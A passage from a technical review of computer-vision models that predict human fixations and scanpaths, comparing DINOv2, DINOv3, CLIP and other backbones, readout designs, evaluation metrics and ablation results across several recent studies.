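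The stated reason for combining CLIP and DINOv2 is that CLIP encodes the scene as a whole and DINOv2 encodes precise local detail, so a readout using both should be able to judge objects in context. This is plausible, but a higher score for the pair wouldn't confirm it, because two different networks often do better together even when neither has a special role. DeepGaze IIE, for example, gained from combining several networks that had all been trained on ImageNet. A more direct test would compare the pair with two DINOv2 models, or two CLIP models, with the same total number of channels.

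Any benefit from DINOv2 also can't be attributed to self-supervision alone, because its training set is about a hundred times the size of ImageNet. Comparing it with DeepGaze IIE's networks therefore changes both the amount of data and the use of labels. A version with only DINOv2 is simple to build, with 1,536 channels and a readout of 16,220 parameters, and it halves the number of networks to run.

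### Where the predictions fail

Kümmerer and colleagues looked for images on which the model did much worse than inter-observer consistency. It missed a low-level pattern in one image, a broken circle that people looked at, and an abstract drawing in another. It also gave too much probability to a dish in the background and to a person's legs, in a picture where people looked instead at a place hidden behind something. It did much better than DeepGaze IIE on a hidden face, a musical instrument and a toy animal under somebody's foot.

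Using their improved estimate of human consistency, Agrawal and colleagues found different and larger failures. On the six worst images, the model fell 0.84 to 1.0 bits short, compared with 0.2 to 0.35 bits in the earlier analysis. Two of the six were paintings. On others, the model missed things that matter only because of the scene around them, such as road markings in the foreground of a river view. It also gave more weight to large or unusual lettering than to small text that people wanted to read, such as an artist's name on a ticket.

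A failure can mean that the features lack the necessary information, or that the readout didn't learn to use it. The broken circle may be a case of missing information. It attracts the eye because it differs from its surroundings, and a readout of 1 × 1 convolutions can't compare a location with its surroundings, so the features must already contain that comparison. DINOv2's training does little to encourage features that preserve simple contrast, since it rewards similar outputs for crops with different colours and amounts of blur.

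An older model could help test this. In *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction*, Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues (2017) applied the DeepGaze readout to just 30 channels that record local brightness, colour and contrast at five scales. On CAT2000, which includes cartoons and fractals, this model scores −0.02 bits in the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark. That is better than DeepGaze I, which uses AlexNet's object features and scores −0.15, but worse than DeepGaze II, which scores 0.08. Adding the 30 channels to DeepGaze MSDB would add only 300 parameters. If the broken circle then stood out in the prediction, the frozen features were missing the contrast.

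Errors on paintings and drawings seem to come more from the training data. The gaze datasets consist mostly of photographs, so the readout has had few examples of where people look in a painting, even if DINOv2's features distinguish a painted face from a painted wall. Fitting the readout to fixations on a few hundred paintings, with the networks still frozen, would help only if the features contain the information needed to predict those fixations.

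Fixations on a hidden object are harder to predict. The patches at its location show whatever is in front of it, so the readout would have to predict the fixation from the rest of the scene. Self-attention carries some of that context into each token, but DINOv2's training doesn't require the token to encode whether its location is worth checking.

The DeepGaze models have had trouble with text since 2016, but the kind of error has changed. DeepGaze II missed a faint logo on a shop window and a sign distorted by perspective, probably because VGG-19 had no good features for such text. On the ticket, DeepGaze MSDB ranks the prominent words above the important ones. People can judge importance by reading, but the model's readout scores each location from DINOv2 and CLIP features, so it has to rely mostly on how text looks.

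### Predicting fixations from 49 nameable dimensions

None of the 2,560 channels has a name, so DeepGaze MSDB can predict a fixation without giving a reason for it in words. Kämmer, Kroner and Hebart (2025), in *Interpretable prediction of human fixations from behavior-derived representational dimensions*, start from the opposite end. Earlier work had derived 49 dimensions, such as "animal", "fire" and "furniture", from people's judgements of which objects are similar. Their method has three steps:

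1. A linear model estimates the image's score *s<sub>d</sub>* on each dimension *d* from the activations of a CLIP network.
2. RISE, applied to each score in turn, gives one map *M<sub>d</sub>* per dimension.
3. The prediction is the sum of the maps, weighted by the scores:

$$\hat F = \sum_{d=1}^{49} s_d\,M_d$$

No step uses fixations. On MIT1003, the results were:

| | AUC | Shuffled AUC | CC | NSS |
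|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 dimensions | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| Itti–Koch model | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| Fixation map of another image | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The dimensions predict fixations clearly better than the map from a wrong image and about as well as the classical Itti–Koch model. They do far worse than DeepGaze MSDB, whose AUC on MIT1003 is 0.905. Kämmer and colleagues got similar results on 1,854 pictures of single objects, but that test measures agreement with another model because it used DeepGaze IIE's predictions instead of recorded fixations.

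The maps for "animal", "fire" and "baby" predicted fixations well when scored separately, while those for "flat pattern", "furniture" and "long" predicted them badly. Some maps did worse than chance, meaning that people tended to look outside the areas those maps highlighted. Yet the weighted sum gives these dimensions positive weight whenever the image scores highly on them. For a photograph of a cat on a large sofa, the summed map has a bright patch on the sofa because the sofa is prominent in the image, whether or not anyone looks at it.

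The concept names also only partly explain why people look where they do. RISE shows which regions raise the "animal" score of a linear model on top of CLIP. If people look at the same regions, they may be responding to the animal's eyes, its movement or its contrast with the grass, all of which fall under "animal".

Much of the gap in accuracy may come from the lack of training on fixations rather than from the use of named dimensions. Kämmer and colleagues plan to try other weights. A further test would be to feed the 49 maps to DeepGaze MSDB's readout, with the same training data and centre bias. If the resulting model were nearly as accurate as the full one, a few dozen nameable properties would be enough to predict most of where people look. If it were much less accurate, the missing information would have to be in the parts of the features that the 49 names don't cover.

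## Predicting scanpaths and task-driven gaze with DINO-family backbones

A fixation map leaves out the order in which people look and cannot change with their task, so models that predict order or account for the viewer's task need a different kind of output. In several of the experiments below, how a model turned image features into that output mattered more than which network supplied the features.

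### Why one map is not enough

A scanpath is a sequence of fixations *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f<sub>N</sub>*, each with a position and usually a duration. For an image *I* and a task *c*, its probability is a product in which every fixation depends on the earlier ones:

$$p(f_1,\dots,f_N \mid I,c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(f_i \mid f_1,\dots,f_{i-1},\,I,\,c)$$

A fixation map records only where fixations fell, not their order. Suppose the map for a photograph of someone walking a dog assigns half the fixations to the person's face and half to the dog. The sequences face, dog, face, dog and face, face, dog, dog both produce this map. Drawing four fixations independently from the map would also reproduce it on average, but one time in eight all four would land on the same target.

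Where people look depends on their task. In a kitchen, someone searching for a bowl looks along the counter, while someone searching for a clock looks at the walls, so a single fixation map for the kitchen has to average the two. The usual benchmark is COCO-Search18, in which ten people searched photographs for one of 18 kinds of object. The target is present in 3,101 images and absent from another 3,101. When it is absent, people have to decide when to give up, so a model must predict the length of the search as well as its path.

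### How to compare two scanpaths

MultiMatch represents a scanpath as a sequence of vectors, each running from one fixation to the next. It aligns two sequences and scores their similarity from 0 to 1 on the shape, length and direction of the vectors and the position and duration of the fixations.

Other measures turn each scanpath into a string, with one letter per image region. Sequence edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. If a person looks at face, dog, sign, dog (FDSD) and the model predicts face, sign, dog (FSD), the distance is 1. ScanMatch also aligns the strings, but it gives partial credit for nearby regions and can repeat letters in proportion to each fixation's duration. *Learned but Not Read* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5 × 5 grid for edit distance and a 16 × 12 grid for ScanMatch. On its 1,680 × 1,050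 images, a cell of the coarser grid measures 336 × 210 pixels, so edit distance can ignore a large error within a cell but count a tiny one across a border in full. The Sequence Score replaces the grid with clusters of human fixations, and the Semantic Sequence Score uses the type of object at each fixation.

People's scanpaths differ, so the highest similarity to human scanpaths isn't always the best result. In *Modeling Human Gaze Behavior with Diffusion Models for Unified Scanpath Prediction*, Cartella, Cuculo and colleagues (2025) therefore compute two sets of similarity scores, one between generated and human scanpaths and one between different people's scanpaths. They report the KL divergence between the two distributions, so zero is best, and a model scores worse if its scanpaths resemble people's more closely than people's resemble each other. A ScanMatch result of 0.02 is thus very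 good in their tables but very poor in those of Guo and colleagues, who report the similarity itself.

Cartella and colleagues add two measures of variety. The first is the share of human scanpaths that at least one generated scanpath matches closely enough. It doesn't penalise implausible extras. The second, with *g* for the generated scanpaths, *h* for the human ones and SS for the average Sequence Score, is

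$$\mathrm{DSS} = \frac{\mathrm{SS}(g,h)}{1+\left|\mathrm{SS}(g,g)-\mathrm{SS}(h,h)\right|}$$

A model that always repeats the same scanpath has an SS(*g*,*g*) of 1. If SS(*g*,*h*) and SS(*h*,*h*) are both 0.4, its DSS is 0.25, compared with 0.4 for a model that varies as much as people do.

### How ScanDiff generates a scanpath

ScanDiff, the model that Cartella and colleagues propose, starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a scanpath is left, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture:

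1. Resize the photograph to 518 × 518 pixels and run it through DINOv2's ViT-B/14, in the version with registers. The result is a 37 × 37 grid of patch tokens, 1,369 in all.
2. Encode the task with CLIP's text encoder. For a search the text is the name of the target, such as "laptop", and for free viewing it is an empty string.
3. Attach the task vector to every patch token and project each pair to 512 numbers.
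4. Draw a random matrix *z<sub>T</sub>* with 16 rows of 512 numbers, one row for each possible fixation.
5. Pass the rows through a six-layer transformer. Self-attention exchanges information between the fixations, and cross-attention brings in information from the patches. The output is an estimate of the noise-free rows. Use it to make the current rows slightly less noisy, and repeat, for 1,000 steps in total.
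6. Convert each final row into two coordinates and a duration. A second output estimates whether the row is a real fixation, and the scanpath ends before the first row that isn't.

Training runs the other way. It embeds a recorded scanpath as *z*<sub>0</sub> and adds Gaussian noise ε in small amounts β<sub>t</sub>:

$$z_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;z_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The transformer φ learns to recover *z*<sub>0</sub> from any *z<sub>t</sub>*. With *V* for the combined image and task features, and *f<sub>i</sub>* for a fixation's coordinates and duration, the loss is

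$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left\| z_0 - \phi(z_t, V) \right\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left\| f_i - \hat f_i \right\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{val} + \mathcal{L}_T$$

where the hat marks a prediction, the second term adds up the absolute errors in position and duration, the third trains the length and the last keeps the fully noisy state centred on zero.

ScanDiff produces different scanpaths for the same image because it starts from different random noise each time. If half the viewers look left first and half look right, the single guess with the smallest squared error is the midpoint, where nobody looks. ScanDiff's first estimate, made from pure noise, will also be close to that average. But each step builds on the slightly less noisy rows from the step before, so a small random shift to the left grows until the scanpath goes left. Another random start may lead to the right. ScanDiff has no input that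 identifies a viewer, so its samples represent a population, and it can't predict a particular person's gaze.

### ScanDiff against earlier models

For free viewing, Cartella and colleagues trained on 70% of the images in COCO-FreeView and MIT1003 combined, and retrained four earlier models on the same data. ChenLSTM is a recurrent network, GazeXplain also explains its fixations in words, TPP-Gaze models the timing of fixations as a random process, and DeepGaze III predicts positions without durations. On the COCO-FreeView test images, the divergences from human agreement were:

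| Lower is better | MultiMatch, average | MultiMatch, duration only | ScanMatch with durations | ScanMatch without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChenLSTM | 0.280 | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.110 |
| GazeXplain | 0.141 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| TPP-Gaze | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.226 |
| DeepGaze III | 0.031 | – | – | 0.348 |
| ScanDiff | 0.078 | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

The ranking of these models depends on the measure. On both datasets, ScanDiff scores best on ScanMatch and the Sequence Score when they include fixation durations. Without durations, GazeXplain beats it in three of the four comparisons. Cartella and colleagues conclude that ScanDiff models timing well, but it has the worst MultiMatch duration score of the retrained models on both datasets. Perhaps it predicts the total time spent in each region well but not the length of individual fixations.

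ScanDiff's results on visual search are much stronger. With the target present, its average MultiMatch divergence is 0.048. Cartella and colleagues call this a 71% reduction from the second-best model, GazeXplain, at 0.167, but their table lists HAT at 0.118. HAT doesn't predict durations, and over the four dimensions it does predict, ScanDiff averages 0.052, which is 56% lower. GazeXplain does have a lower ScanMatch divergence with durations in this condition (0.010, against 0.037 for ScanDiff). With the target absent, ScanDiff is ahead of every other model on all seven measures in the main comparison.

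It also transfers to new photographs better than the other models. In the supplement to *Modeling Human Gaze Behavior with Diffusion Models for Unified Scanpath Prediction* (2025), Cartella and colleagues test it on OSIE, a dataset it was not trained on. Its average MultiMatch divergence there is 0.057, and the next best is 0.107. But its ScanMatch divergence with durations is 0.219, about 15 times its value on COCO-FreeView. Scanpath models evidently have the same problem with new datasets that Kümmerer and colleagues measured for fixation maps.

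### How much does DINOv2 contribute?

Cartella and colleagues also swapped ScanDiff's components one at a time. The measures include durations, and the search images contain the target:

| Lower is better | Free viewing, MultiMatch | Free viewing, ScanMatch | Search, MultiMatch | Search, ScanMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (ScanDiff) | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50 for the image | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
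| CLIP's ViT-B for the image | 0.058 | 0.199 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| RoBERTa for the text | 0.110 | 0.181 | 0.076 | 0.143 |
| No cross-attention | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.439 | 1.839 |

DINOv2 is the best image backbone for search, but the older ResNet-50 performs almost as well and has the better MultiMatch score in free viewing. Removing cross-attention and simply joining the image features to the noisy scanpath multiplies the ScanMatch divergence in search by about 50, while switching from DINOv2 to ResNet-50 multiplies it by 1.4.

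The free-viewing results call for caution. The text input in free viewing is an empty string, so the text encoder gives the same vector for every image. Yet replacing CLIP's text encoder with RoBERTa, a model trained only on text, raised the ScanMatch divergence from 0.015 to 0.181. Raising the maximum scanpath length from 16 to 32 gave 0.204. In all, four unrelated changes gave ScanMatch divergences between 0.17 and 0.21 and nearly identical Sequence Score divergences (0.111 to 0.113). It seems that training usually settles into either a good solution or a particular bad one, but the table has no repeated runs to show how often each happens. CLIP's poor result as an image backbone may be due as much to this as to its features.

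### Information that the readout leaves unused

ScanDiff and competing models differ in almost every respect, so comparing their scores can't tell us whether a weak model has poor features or uses good ones badly. Guo and colleagues separate these explanations by changing only how they read fixation coordinates from a trained network. Their features form a 24 × 32 grid and come from a frozen Mask R-CNN, an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, rather than from DINO. The study therefore provides evidence about readouts but doesn't compare backbones.

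The main model predicts up to 16 fixations at once and has two outputs for each. A regression head gives two coordinates directly. A map head gives a probability *p<sub>g</sub>* for each of the 768 grid cells, and the training loss compares this map with a small blob around the recorded fixation. In normal use the map serves only as an aid to training, and the regression head supplies the answer. Guo and colleagues took the answer from the map instead, with the same weights:

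$$\hat x = \sum_g \tilde p_g\, r_g, \qquad \tilde p_g = \frac{p_g^{1/\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\kappa}}$$

Here *r<sub>g</sub>* is the centre of cell *g*. With κ = 1 the result is the plain average position, which can fall between two peaks. They chose κ = 0.5, which squares the probabilities before averaging. If the map gives probability 0.8 to a cell at 0.2 of the image's width and probability 0.2 to a cell at 0.8, the plain average is 0.32 and the sharpened average is 0.24, much closer to the main peak.

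On COCO-Search18 with the target present, the results were:

| Source of the coordinates | ScanMatch | Edit distance (lower is better) | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 0.246 | – | 2.70 |
| Regression, trained without the map | 0.253 | 4.60 | 0.50 |
| Regression, trained with the map | 0.364 | 3.64 | 0.74 |
| Same weights, average of the map | 0.473 | 3.20 | 2.05 |
| Same weights, sharpened map | 0.504 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
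| Sharpened map, adjusted stopping | 0.519 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| HAT-SF | 0.515 | 2.12 | 3.68 |
| Other people | 0.539 | 2.13 | 2.98 |

Plain regression barely outperforms a model that always predicts the centre of the image, but the network trained with the sharpened map learned where the targets were. Excluding the first fixation, one of the next three fixations landed on the target in 24% of cases with regression and 78% with the sharpened map, compared with 83% for people.

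The regression head loses information in two ways. First, it receives task information only as an average over the whole image, so for a given photograph, changing the target from a bowl to a clock shifts all 16 fixations by the same amount (before a final squashing function). When the head received more spatial information, the ScanMatch gain from reading the map's plain average fell from 0.106 to 0.016. Second, its loss favors the average of several plausible positions. Sharpening corrects this, and it added about 0.03 regardless of how much spatial information the head received. Much of the headline gap therefore comes from the head's very limited spatial input, and better-designed regression models have less to gain. When Guo and colleagues added a map head to Gazeformer, an existing model, its score rose from 0.416 to 0.456.

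A third version drops the regression head and trains through the map from the start. With the same readout and stopping rule, it did no better (a difference of −0.001, 95% interval −0.008 to 0.006), apparently because the features were already good enough.

A scanpath model's score can depend more on when it stops than on where it looks. With the target absent, the uncorrected model made 15.5 fixations on average, close to its limit of 16, while people made 5.6. Setting the stopping threshold to match the average human scanpath length raised ScanMatch from 0.137 to 0.275, and adding the sharpened map raised it to 0.320. Using the same fixed length for every image worked about as well as the threshold. The model made too many fixations because its training loss ignored all positions after the first stop. When Guo and colleagues corrected the loss, adjusting the threshold lowered the score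 slightly, but the sharpened map still raised it by 0.055.

Sharpening doesn't help every model. HAT-SF, a version of HAT on the same feature grid, chooses one fixation at a time by taking the brightest cell of each map. Averaging with κ = 0.5 instead lowered its ScanMatch on the development images from 0.505 to 0.398. Each fixation affects the next, so one that lands between two objects can also make the later ones less accurate.

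Guo and colleagues designed the readout after seeing results on the target-present test images, so those scores are somewhat inflated. The gains on the target-absent images and on a question-answering dataset, which played no part in the design, are firmer evidence. They didn't test free viewing. Neither fault is specific to Mask R-CNN, so a DINOv2 model with a similar head would probably have both. Swapping in DINOv2's patch grid would be an easy way to check.

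### OpenVAM: a map from DINOv3 and reasons from a language model

OpenVAM also takes a text instruction, but the instruction describes the type of image, such as a natural scene or a web page, not what the viewer is looking for. The model predicts one fixation map per image, without the order of fixations, and adds a short description of what attracts attention and why.

Hooshanfar and colleagues divide the work so that learning to write doesn't disturb the map. Features from layers 3, 6 and 9 of a DINOv3 ViT-B/16 go straight to the map decoder. Those from layer 12 first pass through Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, and then return to the decoder as its coarsest input. Training has three stages:

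1. Train the DINOv3 encoder and the map decoder on fixation maps, without the language model.
2. Attach the language model with its weights frozen, and continue training the encoder, the decoder and the adapter that links the two models.
3. Freeze the encoder and the map decoder, then train the adapter and a small set of added weights in the language model to write explanations.

The DINOv3 pathway accounts for nearly all of the map's accuracy. CC on MIT1003 was 0.817 after the first stage and 0.829 after the full procedure. The later stages raised CC by 0.006 to 0.016 across the six datasets, but lowered NSS on OSIE from 3.90 to 3.84. Training everything at once gave a CC of 0.797 on MIT1003, which is worse than the first stage alone.

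The size of the language model hardly matters on familiar data, with CC on SALICON between 0.911 and 0.914 for all four sizes. It may matter more on unfamiliar images. On one set of only 29 photographs, CC was 0.720 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.802 with the 7-billion-parameter one.

The explanations aren't evidence of why people looked where they did, because no viewer gave a reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reference texts from each image and its measured fixation map, and an annotator checked that the objects were visible and in the right places. OpenVAM's language model generates its text from image features rather than the finished map, so the text can emphasize something the map shows only faintly. In one example, both versions of OpenVAM list a woman's face or figure first, while the predicted map is brighter on the television she is pointing at.

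### Fixations on 3D surfaces

Predicting gaze on a 3D object means predicting it across a surface, but DINO accepts only 2D images. In *Learning Human Visual Attention on 3D Surfaces Through Geometry-Queried Semantic Priors*, Pahari and Kumain (2026) therefore render the object from 100 viewpoints. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adds a realistic texture to each view, guided by the object's depth and surface direction. Each point on the surface then receives 768 numbers from DINOv2's ViT-B/14 and 1,280 from inside Stable Diffusion, averaged over the views. Both networks stay frozen and run once per object.

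A separate network for 3D points encodes the shape. Its features serve as queries in a cross-attention layer, with the image features as keys and values, and a small readout predicts how likely people are to look at each point. On SAL3D, a set of 58 objects that 32 people viewed in virtual reality, the full model reached a CC of 0.849, compared with 0.662 for the best earlier model. The ablation gives:

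| Features | CC | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| Shape and Stable Diffusion | 0.728 | 0.257 |
| Shape and DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.231 |
| All three | 0.849 | 0.164 |

DINOv2 alone provides about two thirds of the total gain from image features, and Stable Diffusion alone provides about half, so their contributions partly overlap. But the DINOv2-only result also depends on Stable Diffusion, because DINOv2 processed images that Stable Diffusion had textured. Some of DINOv2's apparent contribution may come from details, such as eyes or buttons, that Stable Diffusion added to the bare surface. Running DINOv2 on plain grey renderings would show whether this is so.

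Other choices mattered about as much. With 25 views instead of 100, CC fell to 0.713, below the score of DINOv2 alone with all the views. Using 200 views raised CC only to 0.853. Joining the shape and image features without cross-attention gave a CC of 0.783.

The scanpaths that Pahari and Kumain generate on these surfaces are less convincing. An agent moves from point to point and is rewarded for reaching places with high predicted saliency and penalized for returning to them. The reward doesn't take into account the order of recorded fixations. At each step the agent can move only to one of the six nearest points on the mesh, whereas a human saccade can cross the whole object. The scanpaths have a MultiMatch score of 0.51, but Pahari and Kumain give no score for other models or humans to compare it with.

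### Choosing a backbone and a readout

The base-size DINOv2 with registers is a sensible first backbone for a scanpath model. It works in ScanDiff, and a ViT-B is small enough to train repeatedly, which is essential given the odd pattern in ScanDiff's ablations. The base size is also the easiest to compare with published results, because ScanDiff, OpenVAM and the 3D model all use it. DINOv3 is worth trying second. None of these studies compares DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the same gaze readout, so choosing DINOv3 for its better segmentation scores would be a guess.

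The reasons for freezing the backbone are mostly practical. Frozen features need to be computed only once, so trying ten readouts takes little more compute than trying one. Hooshanfar and colleagues trained OpenVAM's encoder on about 15,500 images, two thirds of them from SALICON's mouse data, but none of their stages includes a frozen encoder for comparison. To justify fine-tuning, the fine-tuned encoder should beat a frozen version on a dataset that was not used to train either.

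The input resolution a model needs depends on the smallest object viewers look for. On a 1,680 × 1,050 photograph, one of ScanDiff's patches covers about 45 × 28 pixels, while OpenVAM's 256-pixel input gives patches of 105 × 66, which could each contain a whole fork or clock. ScanDiff's square input also makes objects 1.6 times taller relative to their width. An input of 518 × 322 pixels would nearly preserve the photograph's shape and keep the same horizontal detail, with 851 patches instead of 1,369.

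Most of the remaining effort should go into the readout. It should connect each fixation to individual patches through cross-attention or a map, because averaging over the image discards the locations. If the model produces a map for each fixation, comparing several ways of reading coordinates from it takes minutes and no training. Predicted scanpath lengths should be compared with human ones before any other score is considered, since a model that never ends its scanpaths will do badly with any backbone. A larger DINO becomes worth using when the maps peak in the wrong place, because changing how coordinates are read from them can't fix that.
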